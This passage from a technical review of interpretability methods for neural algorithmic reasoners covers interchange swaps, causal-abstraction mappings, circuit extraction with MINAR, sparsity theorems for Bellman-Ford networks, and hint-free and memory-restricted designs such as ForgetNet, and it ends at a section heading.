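Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from the token for *D*. For each question, they chose three donors, one that differed from it only in the number, one only in the base and one only in the digit position. Each donor had a different correct answer. They replaced what the output positions received from the token for *D* at every layer and left the token's own states unchanged.

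| Donor differs in | Answers unchanged | Answers that follow the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100% | 0% |
| Base | 100% | 0% |
| Digit position | 0% | 99.84% |

If this route carried the quotient, changing the number should have changed the output. For example, when the donor's number is 100, the quotient is 6.25, and an output computed from it would change from 15 to 6. The route carried no usable information about the number or the base. This also rules out the power, which depends on the base whenever *D* is above zero.

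The timing fits this interpretation. When Darade and Thorat blocked the output's attention to the token from layer 2 onwards, accuracy stayed at 91%, but when they blocked it from layer 1 onwards, accuracy fell to 35%. The output depends mainly on information it receives from the token very early, whereas the quotient is easiest to decode from layer 2. A search for the most important connections also found that the number, base and digit position reach the output by largely separate routes.

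Their conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. They claim only that the output does not read the decodable intermediates from the token for *D*. This does not rule out the network carrying out the formula, because a similar calculation could take place at the output positions, and they did not work out how those positions combine the three inputs.

They also suggest why a network might contain quantities that it doesn't pass on. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so a transformation useful at the output may produce related quantities elsewhere as a by-product. This explanation could apply even more strongly to reasoners, whose processor uses the same weights at every node and every step. It is a conjecture for both kinds of network, and three training runs on one arithmetic task are too little evidence to show how common such by-products are.

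In other networks, better decoding of intermediate values has come with greater use of them. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, trained networks on functions whose intermediate values they knew. Linear probes decoded these values better from networks that learned which of their neurons to connect than from ordinary dense networks. The networks that learned their connections also agreed better with the correct result after swaps than the dense networks did.

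### Swaps in networks that repeat the same step

Looped transformers are closer to reasoners because they apply the same block of layers repeatedly. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied them on a task of following links in a knowledge graph. The input gives a starting entity and a list of relations, such as "employer of", and the network must find the entity at the end of the chain. Training covered chains of up to 11 links and rewarded only the final answer.

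In one of the two types of network that Liang and colleagues studied, the intermediate entities appear one after another along the list of relations. The researchers replaced the state of the fifth entity with the corresponding state from a run with the same relations but a different start. On chains of 14 links, the next entity changed as the task's rule predicts in 90.6% of cases, and the final answer did so in 73.4%. A swap at the twelfth entity, beyond the reach of any training chain, changed the next entity correctly in 56% of cases.

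They also moved an early entity to a later position in the chain, where a different relation applies. The network gave an average probability of 0.34 to the entity that the new relation leads to, and 0.04 to the one that followed in the donor's run. This is the same comparison as between 5 and 8 on the four-node graph.

The same networks also contain a value that a decoder can read but the next step can hardly use. After several further passes, the network's own output layer still identified the early entity correctly in 96.9% of cases. But when Liang and colleagues moved this older state to a new position, the score for the correct next entity was 0.038, compared with 0.650 for a freshly computed state. Adding one fixed direction to the older state raised the score to 0.698.

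In a reasoner, the donor's value should come from the same step as the value it replaces. If a distance from a later step has no effect, the processor may still use distances, but only in a form that marks them as new. A probe fitted to all steps together could easily miss this difference in form.

No published study appears to make such a swap in a graph network trained on CLRS and compare the result with what the algorithm would do after the same change. *MINAR* uses a similar method, estimating the effect of patching each connection from gradients, but its aim is to find the connections that matter, and it doesn't change an algorithm's variable. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi transplanted whole hidden states between runs of breadth-first search to test explanations of a fault.

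Researchers have used interchange interventions on graph networks for other purposes. *LLM Enhancers for GNNs* (2025) applies them to a task where each node belongs to the most common class among its neighbours. *Introducing Expertise Logic into Graph Representation Learning from A Causal Perspective* (2023) uses them in training, so that the network learns to produce the output that an expert's rules would give after a swap. A successful swap in such a network would result partly from the training loss, just as successful decoding does in a network trained on hints.

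### How a flexible mapping can force a match

When researchers don't know where a network stores a variable, they can search for a mapping that isolates it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the general form, in which an invertible function φ translates the hidden state into new coordinates, the swap takes place there, and the inverse translates the result back:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}\left(\varphi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \varphi(h_{\text{donor}})\right)\big)$$

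Training adjusts φ until the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's as often as possible. If φ can only rotate the state, training searches for the directions to swap. If φ can be any invertible function, the test becomes uninformative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that some such φ aligns almost any network that solves a task with almost any algorithm for it. The proof assumes, among other things, that the hidden state preserves all information about the input and that some hidden state produces each possible output.

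The reason is that φ can compute the algorithm's answer itself. After the swap, the new coordinates contain information about both the base and the donor. A flexible enough inverse can use this information to work out what the algorithm would answer and select a hidden state that makes the network output it, so the network contributes little more than its last layers.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random weights on a task in which the model must complete a story ending in "Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. With a flexible φ, these models matched the proposed algorithm after 100% of swaps, although they could not do the task. They no longer matched the algorithm when the test sentences used names absent from φ's training data.

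Restricting φ to linear maps avoids the general problem. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. But even linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model answered correctly without any swap, so they suspect that a linear map can also learn part of the task. Assuming linearity is also not always safe, because networks may store some variables in curved forms.

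The choice resembles the one between linear and nonlinear probes, and similar controls apply. A researcher could test the mapping on new graphs of several sizes and fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the reasoner. Graph networks keep a separate state for each node, so swapping b's entire state requires no fitting. This swap cannot show which entries of the state hold the distance, but if c then receives 5, a fitted mapping cannot have done the addition.

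## Shortest paths, reachability and spanning trees traced to individual neurons

A swap requires the researcher to guess in advance which variable the network uses and where it is stored. *MINAR*, by Jesse He and colleagues (February 2026), avoids this guess by scoring every connection in a trained graph network and extracting a circuit. A circuit is a small set of neurons and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, and removing it destroys that behaviour. In the simplest of the paper's three cases, the circuit is small enough for a person to read the algorithm from its weights.

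### Scoring the connections

The direct way to measure a connection's importance is to remove it, run the network again and see how much the output changes. This takes one run per connection, and even the smallest network in the paper has 18,240 connections (all its weights except the biases). Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

1. Run the network on a clean graph and store the output $z_i$ of every neuron *i*.
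2. Run it on a corrupted graph, which has the same nodes and edges but altered features, and store the outputs $z_i'$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at every neuron, where the loss measures the difference between the final outputs of the two runs.
4. For the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j*, multiply the change in *i* by the gradient at *j*.

All nodes of the graph share the same weights, so each neuron has a separate value for every node. The method averages the products over all nodes *v*:

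$$s_{ij}(G,G') = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\left(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v}\right)\frac{\partial L_v}{\partial z_j^{\,v}}$$

It then averages over many pairs of graphs and takes the absolute value. Because it averages first, a connection that raises the loss at some nodes and lowers it at others can score near zero. Between single neurons, the product should also include the connection's weight, which determines how much of the change in *i* reaches *j*. The printed formula, adapted from work on language models, omits this weight.

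The estimate treats the network as linear between the two inputs. For example, if a ReLU is off on the clean graph, its gradient is zero, even if the corrupted graph would switch it on. A more careful version averages the gradient over 20 points between the clean and corrupted inputs, which takes 20 times as much computation. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) adds that such estimates ignore whether other connections are present, although removing a connection may do harm only when its backup is also missing.

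In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, the median published score of the 20-point type of method is 0.910 on InterpBench, a collection of transformers with known circuits. This score is roughly the probability that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it. In a network with 10 true connections among 18,240, about 1,640 others would then rank above a typical true one. Recovering a circuit exactly therefore requires either a better ranking or a network with few connections that matter.

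### From scores to a circuit

He and colleagues build the circuit from complete paths, because keeping only the highest-scoring connections can leave disconnected pieces that cannot run by themselves. They take the highest-scoring connection not yet in the circuit and add the input-to-output path through it that has the largest total score, repeating this up to *K* times. The signal never loops back within the network, so finding each path takes time proportional to the number of neurons and connections. The resulting circuit always connects inputs to outputs, so it can replace the full network in a test.

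### Ten connections that run Bellman-Ford

The first network follows the experiments in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, by Nerem, Chen and colleagues. It is simpler than a typical CLRS reasoner. It has two message-passing layers, one per Bellman-Ford step, and merges messages by taking their minimum. The source starts with distance 0 and all other nodes with 1,000, which stands for infinity. Training uses graphs of at most 6 nodes and supervises only the final distances, so the network gets no hint for the intermediate step. An L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes unnecessary weights towards zero.

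To corrupt the graphs, He and colleagues set all edge weights to zero and swapped the starting values, giving the source 1,000 and all other nodes 0. The resulting circuit has 10 connections. On test graphs of up to 200 nodes, the circuit alone had a loss of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. The rest of the network alone had a loss of about 21,871.

The size of that last number means little, because the loss sums |1 − true distance / predicted distance| over the nodes and becomes very large when predictions approach zero. For example, predicting 0.001 for a true distance of 1 adds 999 to the loss. The number still shows that the output collapsed, so the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient.

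The ten connections form two groups of five, one for each step. In each group, two connections read a neighbour's distance and the edge weight, and the other three pass on their sum. Written out, an exact circuit of this form computes

$$h_u = a\,\min_t\left(x_t + w_{tu}\right), \qquad \hat d_v = \min_u\left(\frac{h_u}{a} + w_{uv}\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the starting distance of node *t*, and each minimum includes the node itself, with weight 0. The number *a* is an arbitrary scale that the second layer cancels. If *a* is 0.5 in the four-node example, the first layer stores 0.5 for node a and 2 for node b. The second layer undoes this scaling and computes 1 + 2 = 3 for b and 4 + 3 = 7 for c, the same distances Bellman-Ford has in round 2.

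A linear probe on the first layer would decode the distances after step 1 almost perfectly, and the weights show that the second layer of this network uses them. Four more training runs produced circuits that do the same thing with different neurons, so a researcher would have to fit a separate probe to each network.

In another version of the experiment, nodes did not send messages to themselves, so the network had to compare a node's old distance *q* with the best offer *p* from its neighbours in some other way. Its circuit has 17 connections and uses the identity

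$$\min(p, q) = p - \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q)$$

One neuron encodes *p* and another encodes the correction, both up to scale. A linear probe can recover the node's new distance from the two neurons together, but not from either alone. The correction isn't a variable of the trace, so a researcher who probes only for recorded variables would never look for it. The learned weights are slightly off, so the correction begins only when *p* exceeds *q* by about 3%. When the difference is smaller, the network keeps the longer route.

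### Why a sparse network has to implement the algorithm

Nerem and colleagues prove a theorem that explains the ten-connection circuit. Take a network with *L* layers, built from small networks of *m* layers each, and train it on *K* steps of Bellman-Ford. The loss is the average error over the *M* reachable nodes in the training set, plus a penalty η for every non-zero parameter. The training set must include certain small graphs, most of them paths. Suppose that training brings the loss within ε of its lowest possible value, where

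$$0 < \varepsilon < \eta < \frac{1}{2M(mL + mK + K)}$$

Then the predicted distance of every node in every graph satisfies

$$(1 - M\varepsilon)\, d_v^{(K)} \;\le\; \hat d_v \;\le\; (1 + M\varepsilon)\, d_v^{(K)}$$

where $d_v^{(K)}$ is the true distance after *K* steps. The only restriction on the graph is that its edge weights add up to less than the number standing for infinity.

The proof counts non-zero parameters. Exact Bellman-Ford needs *mL* + *mK* + *K* of them, which is 10 when *m*, *L* and *K* are all 2. No network with fewer can fit the special training graphs, so the lowest possible loss is 10η. A network with 11 has a loss of at least 11η, which is more than ε above the minimum. Any network within ε of the minimum must therefore have exactly 10, placed so that they carry the distances and edge weights through both steps. Only a few scaling factors can still vary, and the training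 paths force these to be nearly correct.

Gradient descent cannot directly minimise a count of non-zero parameters, so the experiments use the L1 penalty instead. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training gets close to the minimum, but anyone can compute a trained network's loss and check whether it is low enough for the theorem to apply. Nerem and colleagues report that their network passes this check.

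They also trained a network without the penalty. On random graphs of 1,000 nodes, its error after two steps was 0.0183, compared with 0.0035 for the sparse network. When they applied each network three times in a row to get six steps, the error rose to 0.0951 without the penalty and to 0.0041 for the sparse network. A network can thus be fairly accurate over the number of steps it was trained on without having learned a step that it can repeat accurately.

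Wittig and colleagues replace the count with a differentiable penalty, a version of L1 with a different strength for each layer. For *K*-step distances, they need only *K* + 1 training paths. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, with ε below ½, every predicted distance is within ε(*d* + 1) of the true *K*-step distance *d*. In their experiments on graphs of 1,024 nodes, the average test error was 0.0033 with the new penalty, 0.0056 with ordinary L1, and 0.0369 with a penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without removing them.

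Their result requires the network to have exactly *K* layers and pass a single number in each message, and both the penalty and the edge weights in the training set grow exponentially with *K*. They don't prove that gradient descent reaches the minimum. Neither theorem applies to an ordinary CLRS reasoner, which trains on random graphs and without a penalty designed to leave as few weights as possible.

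### The circuit shrinks after the network generalises

He and colleagues also extracted circuits at earlier stages of training. After about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set), the full network already performed well on the larger test graphs, and its circuit had 73 connections and a loss of 0.0578. The circuit shrank to 31 connections after 2,000 epochs and to its final 10 by about epoch 3,000. In the version without messages from a node to itself, the last unnecessary connections disappeared only around epoch 18,000.

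He and colleagues found that the extra connections, which training later pruned, were a necessary part of the early circuit. The penalty then condensed a working method into fewer connections. In some other networks, the pruned parts are leftovers that memorise examples or apply crude rules. A linear probe would probably score about the same at epochs 1,000 and 3,000, because it can add up a distance that is spread over several neurons. Accuracy on the test graphs also hardly changed, so only the circuit shows that the network became much simpler.

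### Reachability read from the distance

In the second case, the same kind of network also had to predict which nodes the source can reach within two steps. It received a second input for this, set to 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere, so it could have run breadth-first search alongside Bellman-Ford. It predicted reachability for the test graphs with 100% accuracy.

The circuit for both tasks has 11 connections out of 18,432 and is almost identical to the Bellman-Ford circuit. The output for reachability is

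$$\text{output} = -0.2927\,h + 2.6463$$

where *h* is the neuron that holds the distance. A positive output means "reached". The sign changes when *h* is 2.6463 / 0.2927, or about 9.04, so the network declares a node reached if its distance neuron is below 9.04. By itself, the circuit classifies 98.3% of nodes correctly, so the full network's perfect score depends on a few weights outside it.

The formula also explains why accuracy falls to 82.0% when the circuit is removed. With no signal from *h*, the output is 2.6463 for every node, so the network classifies every node as reached. This is correct for the 82.0% of test nodes that are reachable.

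Inferring reachability from distance is sound in principle, because a node is reachable exactly when its distance is finite. CLRS records this fact as a hint for Bellman-Ford. The shortcut's error is to use a fixed threshold in place of infinity. The L1 penalty, which leads to Bellman-Ford in the first case, favours the shortcut in the second because reading reachability from the distance takes only one more connection, while a separate circuit for breadth-first search would need several more weights.

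The four-node example shows where the rule breaks. Suppose that *h* equals the distance in the graph's own units (the real neuron may use another scale). Doubling all edge weights has no effect on which nodes the source can reach, but it changes the network's answer for c:

| Node | Distance after two steps | Output | Distance with doubled weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2.35 | 2 | 2.06 |
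| b | 3 | 1.77 | 6 | 0.89 |
| c | 7 | 0.60 | 14 | −1.45 |

The test set of 300 graphs, with up to 200 nodes each, did not expose this fault because it varied the size of the graphs, while the shortcut depends on the size of the edge weights. In a two-layer network, a distance covers at most two edges, however large the graph is. If the edge weights stay in the same range, reachable nodes keep small distances and unreachable nodes keep values near 1,000, so any threshold between them gives perfect accuracy. Larger graphs, when dense, even make errors less likely because they offer more short routes of two edges.

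A linear probe for "reached" would succeed for the same reason. It could use the same two numbers as the network's own output and score nearly 100% on all of these graphs. That score would be evidence that the hidden state determines reachability, but it would not show whether the network found it by breadth-first search. Two changes to the input would test this. One is to multiply all edge weights by a large number. The other is to move the reachability input's 1 to a different node while leaving the starting distances alone. Breadth-first search would be unaffected by the larger weights and would spread from the new node when the 1 is moved. This network should be affected by the larger weights and should not spread from the new node.

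### Seven algorithms in one network

The third case is closer to the reasoners in the rest of the literature. He and colleagues trained one network on seven CLRS tasks, using the SALSA-CLRS framework and sparse graphs of 4 to 16 nodes. Each task has its own linear encoders and decoders, and all tasks share one processor with 99,712 connections. The validation graphs have 16 nodes and the test graphs have 80.

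| Task | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Depth-first search | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| Dijkstra | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| Prim | 81.2% | 48.2% |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.8% | 82.6% |
| Articulation points | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Bridges | 78.7% | 88.2% |

(An articulation point is a node whose removal disconnects the graph, and a bridge is an edge with the same property.)

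Prim's accuracy falls by 33 percentage points on the larger graphs, compared with 12 for Dijkstra's, even though finding the smallest value in the queue is equally hard for both on a sparse graph. A wrong choice from the queue may matter less in Dijkstra's algorithm, because shortest-path distances can also be computed without a queue, as Bellman-Ford does. The network could use this parallel method for both shortest-path tasks, but the method would not give the right tree for Prim's.

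Even the correct answers for Prim are weak evidence that the network runs the algorithm. If no two edges have the same weight, a node's lightest edge always belongs to the minimum spanning tree. A network could ignore the queue and pick the neighbour across each node's lightest edge as its parent (or across its heaviest edge, for a maximum spanning tree). This rule gives the right parent for every leaf of the tree, apart from the starting node, and for some of the other nodes. In the four-node example, it gives the right parent for a, b and c. Without the rule's score on the same graphs, it is unclear whether 48% shows any ability to follow Prim's algorithm.

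Wittig and colleagues prove that standard message passing cannot compute even the total weight of a minimum spanning tree if nothing distinguishes the nodes. For example, in one six-node graph, edges of weight 1 form a ring through all the nodes, and in another they form two separate triangles. Edges of weight 2 join all remaining pairs in both graphs. Every node then has two edges of weight 1 and three of weight 2, so all nodes compute the same states in both graphs, but the minimum spanning tree weighs 5 in the first and 6 in the second. CLRS distinguishes the nodes with position numbers, so the proof doesn't explain the low score for Prim. It does mean that a network has to use these numbers, or some other mark, to solve such tasks in general.

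### Checking the fidelity formulas

To evaluate the seven circuits, He and colleagues used two scores from Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, a framework for testing explanations of graph networks. Positive fidelity measures whether a circuit is necessary, and negative fidelity measures whether it is sufficient. In the notation of *MINAR*, where $\Phi^{\setminus C}$ is the network without the circuit and $\Phi^{C}$ is the circuit alone, the original definitions are

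$$\mathrm{Fid}^+ = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_v \mathbf{1}\{\Phi_v = \Phi_v^{\setminus C}\}, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^- = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_v \mathbf{1}\{\Phi_v = \Phi_v^{C}\}$$

A perfect circuit has a positive fidelity of 1, because removing it changes every output, and a negative fidelity of 0, because the circuit alone reproduces every output. The formulas printed in *MINAR* have "≠" where Amara and colleagues have "=", which reverses both scores.

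Suppose that removing a circuit changes the output at 90% of nodes and the circuit alone preserves it at 80%. The correct positive and negative fidelity scores are 0.9 and 0.2, and the combined score, the harmonic mean of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, is 0.85. The printed formulas give 0.1 and 0.8, with a combined score of 0.13, so anyone who implements them as printed would give the best circuits the lowest scores. He et al. interpret high positive fidelity as necessity and low negative fidelity as sufficiency, in agreement with the original, so this is probably a misprint rather than an error in the results.

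Circuits chosen by gradients scored better on these measures for most tasks than those chosen by weight size. The simplest gradient method, the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, often beat attribution patching. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight from neuron *i* to neuron *j* is the output of *i* times the gradient at *j*, so the two methods differ mainly in whether they use the output of *i* or the change in that output.

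Both fidelity scores compare a circuit's output with the full network's, whether or not the network's output is correct. A circuit with perfect scores on the Prim task would explain how this network chooses parents, including the wrong ones. It would be a circuit for Prim's algorithm only if the network were running that algorithm.

### What overlapping circuits have in common

He and colleagues compared the circuits by the total size of the weights they share, divided by the total size of the weights in either:

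$$J(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{e \in A \cap B}|W_e|}{\sum_{e \in A \cup B}|W_e|}$$

The circuits for Prim, Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford overlapped considerably, even though each contained less than 1% of the processor's connections. The circuits for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges also overlapped strongly, and the standard algorithms for the last two use depth-first search. Two random selections of 1% of the connections would share almost none, so the network reuses parts of its processor for related tasks. He and colleagues suggest that this could explain why training on related algorithms together can improve performance on each.

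Some of the overlap could have simpler causes. Prim, Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford all receive edge weights, which are set to zero in the corrupted graphs for these tasks, so any connection that reads edge weights is likely to score highly for all three. The measure also favors connections with large weights, which may matter for every task. Choosing connections by the size of their weights alone would produce the same circuit for all seven tasks and an overlap of 1.

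High overlap also doesn't show that the network runs similar algorithms correctly. A single connection outside the shared part could determine whether the network adds the current node's stored value to the edge weight, as Dijkstra does and Prim doesn't. The circuits could also be identical, because the circuit search covers only the processor, and the separate encoders could supply the stored value for only one task. If the network instead treated both tasks as the same problem, the overlap would be high but the answers for Prim would often be wrong. An interchange intervention on one node's stored value would distinguish these possibilities, because the two algorithms use that value differently.

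## Networks that never see the trace, and networks that can carry nothing else

The Bellman-Ford network in *MINAR* stored the distances after one step although training supervised only the final ones. Finding the trace in most CLRS reasoners is less informative, because their loss rewards them for holding it. Two lines of work avoid this problem, though both began as attempts to raise accuracy. Some researchers train reasoners without hints, so the loss does not reward holding the trace. Others limit what a reasoner can pass from one step to the next, ideally to the algorithm's own variables, so that it has no other memory.

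### Training on answers alone

Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) note in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* that hints make reasoners follow the trace better but improve the final output less. When Mahdavi and colleagues compared reasoners with and without hints, the hints mostly lowered accuracy on out-of-distribution tests.

The usual hint-free version of a network drops the hint loss and also stops feeding predicted hints back as inputs, which amounts to removing an extra round of computation at each step. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova kept this loop without supervising it. Their network computes a value for every edge after each step and takes it as input at the next. They used the same type of edge value for every task, because the hint types that CLRS specifies for an algorithm could steer a network towards that algorithm even without supervision.

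They also set the number of steps from the input size alone (*n* for lists and 5*n* for graphs) instead of taking it from the trace. Without hints or the trace's step count, the four sorting tasks in CLRS become a single task, so a network trained on "insertion sort" learns to sort without any information about that algorithm.

These are average scores on inputs of 64 nodes, in percent, over five training runs:

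| Task | No hints, usual design | Hints, baseline | No hints, new design | New design with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 77.3 | 75.3 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Heapsort | 68.5 | 32.1 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Breadth-first search | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.95 | – |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.3 | 96.7 | 95.3 | – |
| Prim | 85.3 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| Binary search | 93.2 | 74.6 | 85.3 | 87.1 |

On insertion sort, the first two scores have standard errors of 7.4 and 5.6, so hints made no measurable difference. On heapsort, hints clearly hurt performance. The new design beat the hint-trained baseline on 14 of 18 tasks, or 11 of 15 if the sorting tasks count as one. It lost on Bellman-Ford, Floyd-Warshall, Prim and depth-first search.

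The sorting average of 90.7% has a standard error of 8.2. Four runs near 99% and one near 57% would give about these figures, so the average may not be close to any single network's score.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tried their sorting network with the step count of each of the four algorithms. It scored 90.7% with the count for insertion sort, 91.0% for bubble sort, 91.1% for quicksort and 89.7% for heapsort. Bubble sort's count grows with the square of the list's length, so many unnecessary steps do little harm to the network's accuracy. The network's pointers settle within the first few steps, which is evidence that it could also work with fewer steps than insertion sort takes. This experiment doesn't show that, because none of the four counts is much shorter than insertion sort's.

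### What the contrastive loss rewards

The last column of the table adds a loss that compares two inputs with each other. For sorting, the two lists have different values in the same relative order, such as 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 and 0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1. Any algorithm that only compares elements takes the same steps on both lists, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained the network to have similar states on both. If $h_i^{(t)}$ and $\tilde h_i^{(t)}$ are the states of element *i* in the two lists after step *t*, and *g* is a small neural network, the loss for one pair has the form

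$$L_t = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp\!\left(g(h_i^{(t)}) \cdot g(\tilde h_i^{(t)})\right)}{\sum_j \exp\!\left(g(h_i^{(t)}) \cdot g(\tilde h_j^{(t)})\right)}$$

It is low when each element's state resembles that of its counterpart more than those of the other elements.

This loss isn't specific to any algorithm, but it still favors some intermediate states over others. The sorting network receives no position numbers, so an element's rank in the sorted order is the reliable way to identify its counterpart. Because the loss applies at every step, including the first, it rewards states that reveal the ranks as early as possible, whereas insertion sort doesn't establish them until the end. In the experiments, the loss did make elements match their counterparts sooner and more reliably. Probing this network for ranks would again find something the loss had rewarded.

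The same idea applies to spanning trees, where the order of the edge weights determines the steps, but it did not improve the score for Prim's algorithm. For shortest paths, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found no useful pairs. Scaling all the weights preserves the steps, but the network's normalisation layers make a scaled copy uninformative.

### Solving for the final state

The equilibrium reasoners of Georgiev and colleagues have neither hints nor a fixed sequence of steps. They look for hidden states *H* that one more round of the processor *P* would leave unchanged:

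$$H^{*} = P\left(H^{*}, U, E\right)$$

Here *U* and *E* are the encoded inputs of the nodes and edges. The justification comes from the theory of programming languages, which defines the meaning of a "while" loop as a fixed point. An algorithm that repeats a step until nothing changes ends in such a state. In Bellman-Ford, the source has distance 0 and the final distances of all other nodes satisfy

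$$d_i = \min_j\left(d_j + w_{ji}\right)$$

Dijkstra's final distances satisfy the same equation, so decoding them from the equilibrium state cannot show which of the two algorithms the network resembles, or whether it resembles either.

Georgiev and colleagues find the equilibrium with Anderson acceleration, which combines several earlier states to better estimate the next one. The search stops once another round would barely change the states. On insertion sort with 64 elements, their network scored 86.9%, compared with 27.1% for a conventional hint-free network with the same type of processor and the correct number of steps. On binary search it did much worse than the conventional network, scoring 59.0% against 94.7%. Over ten tasks, their network averaged 75.4% and the conventional one 71.4%.

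The equilibrium network took 0.026 seconds to sort a list, while the conventional one took 0.568. A solver step takes at least as long as a round of the conventional network, so the solver must have taken at most about one step for every 22 rounds. Georgiev and colleagues treat this speed as a measure of how parallel the learned method is.

To probe such a network, a study must decide which algorithm step should label each solver state. Georgiev and colleagues faced a similar problem when they tried to train an equilibrium network to imitate the states of a conventional reasoner. Their rule for matching the two runs, which allows skipping states but not going back, raised the score on binary search from 59.0% to 77.3%. A probing study could use the same rule, but it would have to apply it to its baselines too, since choosing the best-matching steps can raise any score.

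### Why hint-free networks give the cleaner test

A reasoner trained on Bellman-Ford without hints has no trained hint decoder for a probe to duplicate. Its loss covers the parents, which are the output, but never the distances. If a probe recovers the distances at every step, either the network computes them while finding the parents or the probe's score comes from the inputs and the architecture. The input-only and untrained baselines can then separate these two explanations, since direct training on the distances is already ruled out.

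The most useful values to look for are ones the algorithm later discards, such as the distance of 7 that node c has after round 2 in the four-node example. The correct distance of 6 uses the edge s–a. If messages travel only along edges, that edge's weight takes three rounds to reach c, so the network could not have the 6 after two rounds. The architecture would then partly explain the 7. A fully connected network doesn't have this limit, so it gives a fairer test. Even there, a probe would show only that the network develops the distance. Showing that the next step uses it would require a swap between two runs.

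No published study appears to have fitted probes for trace variables to a standard CLRS reasoner trained without hints. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova decoded their hint-free sorting network at every step, but only to see when its final answer appeared. The two-layer network in *MINAR* is only a partial exception, because its training penalty favoured the solution it found.

### When the decoded state is the whole state

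Restricting the state addresses a different weakness of probing, namely that the trace is usually only one part of what a reasoner carries. Suppose that a reasoner passes only $s^{(t)}$ from one step to the next and also receives the problem's inputs *x* at each step. The reasoner and the algorithm then follow the rules

$$s^{(t+1)} = F\left(s^{(t)}, x\right), \qquad a^{(t+1)} = A\left(a^{(t)}, x\right)$$

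where *a* stands for all the algorithm's variables. If both start in the same state, and *F* agrees with *A* on every state that the algorithm can reach, they stay in the same state forever. In such a network, decoding the state correctly is nearly the same as showing that the network executes the algorithm, because there is no further memory on which the next step could depend. What remains to check is whether *F* agrees with *A* on inputs that nobody has tested, and whether the final output really depends on the state. Existing designs meet these conditions to very different degrees.

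### Concepts between the state and the output

Georgiev, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Concept-based Explainable Reasoning*, put a concept bottleneck before the output. The researchers choose a few yes-or-no concepts and train the network to predict them for each node. The network then computes the output from these concepts alone. For breadth-first search, the two concepts are whether the search has visited the node and whether it has visited any of the node's neighbours. Standard tools can then turn the last part of the network into a logical rule. The rule for breadth-first search is that a node becomes visited if it has a visited neighbour, and that the search continues while some unvisited node has a visited neighbour.

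They also extracted rules for a parallel graph-colouring algorithm and for Kruskal's spanning-tree algorithm. The colouring network was trained on graphs of 20 nodes. On graphs of 100 nodes, the extracted rules were right for 98.9% of node outputs, the same as the network. They could not extract rules for shortest paths because those rules need arithmetic.

The rule for breadth-first search describes only the last part of the computation. The main task in each step is to check whether a node has a visited neighbour, and the network does this before the bottleneck, in layers that the rule doesn't cover. The full hidden state still passes to the next step, so the concepts restrict what the output can depend on but not what information the reasoner can carry between steps.

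### Removing the carried memory

Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, removed that memory. They argue that the hints at one CLRS step contain everything the algorithm needs for the next, so earlier hidden states can only add noise. Their ForgetNet deletes the previous hidden state $h_i^{(t-1)}$ from the processor's input, so only the predicted hints link one step to the next. The floods that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi traced to the hidden state are an example of the harm such noise can do.

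ForgetNet did better than the same network with memory on 23 of the 30 CLRS tasks, but training it was harder. Early in training the predicted hints are mostly wrong, and every later step has to start from them. Bohde and colleagues therefore built a second version, G-ForgetNet, in which a learned gate decides how much of the old state to let through:

$$z_i^{(t)} = \left[x_i^{(t)},\; g_i^{(t)} \odot h_i^{(t-1)}\right], \qquad g_i^{(t)} = \sigma\!\left(\mathrm{MLP}\left(\left[x_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t-1)}\right]\right)\right)$$

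The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and MLP is a small neural network. A penalty on the size of *g* pushes the gate to close as training proceeds. These are the average scores over ten runs, in percent:

| Task | With memory | ForgetNet | G-ForgetNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 70.6 | 95.2 | 98.4 |
| Depth-first search | 30.3 | 97.1 | 74.3 |
| Bellman-Ford | 97.7 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
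| Prim | 92.4 | 94.1 | 95.2 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 53.0 | 38.1 | 56.3 |
| Naive string matching | 80.3 | 62.2 | 97.0 |

G-ForgetNet beat the network with memory on all 30 tasks. On Floyd-Warshall, the state passing through the gate shrank almost to zero during training, and Bohde and colleagues saw similar trends on the other tasks. A small signal can still carry information because later weights can amplify it, so setting the gate to exactly zero at test time would show whether the trained network still relies on that signal.

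Even the plain ForgetNet has two ways to depart from the algorithm. The hints it feeds back are probabilities instead of the algorithm's discrete values. It also receives the original inputs again at every step, so it could ignore its hints and sort the list from scratch at the last step. Feeding it the hints from another list just before the end would test this, since a network that executes insertion sort should then give the wrong answer.

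### States from a finite list

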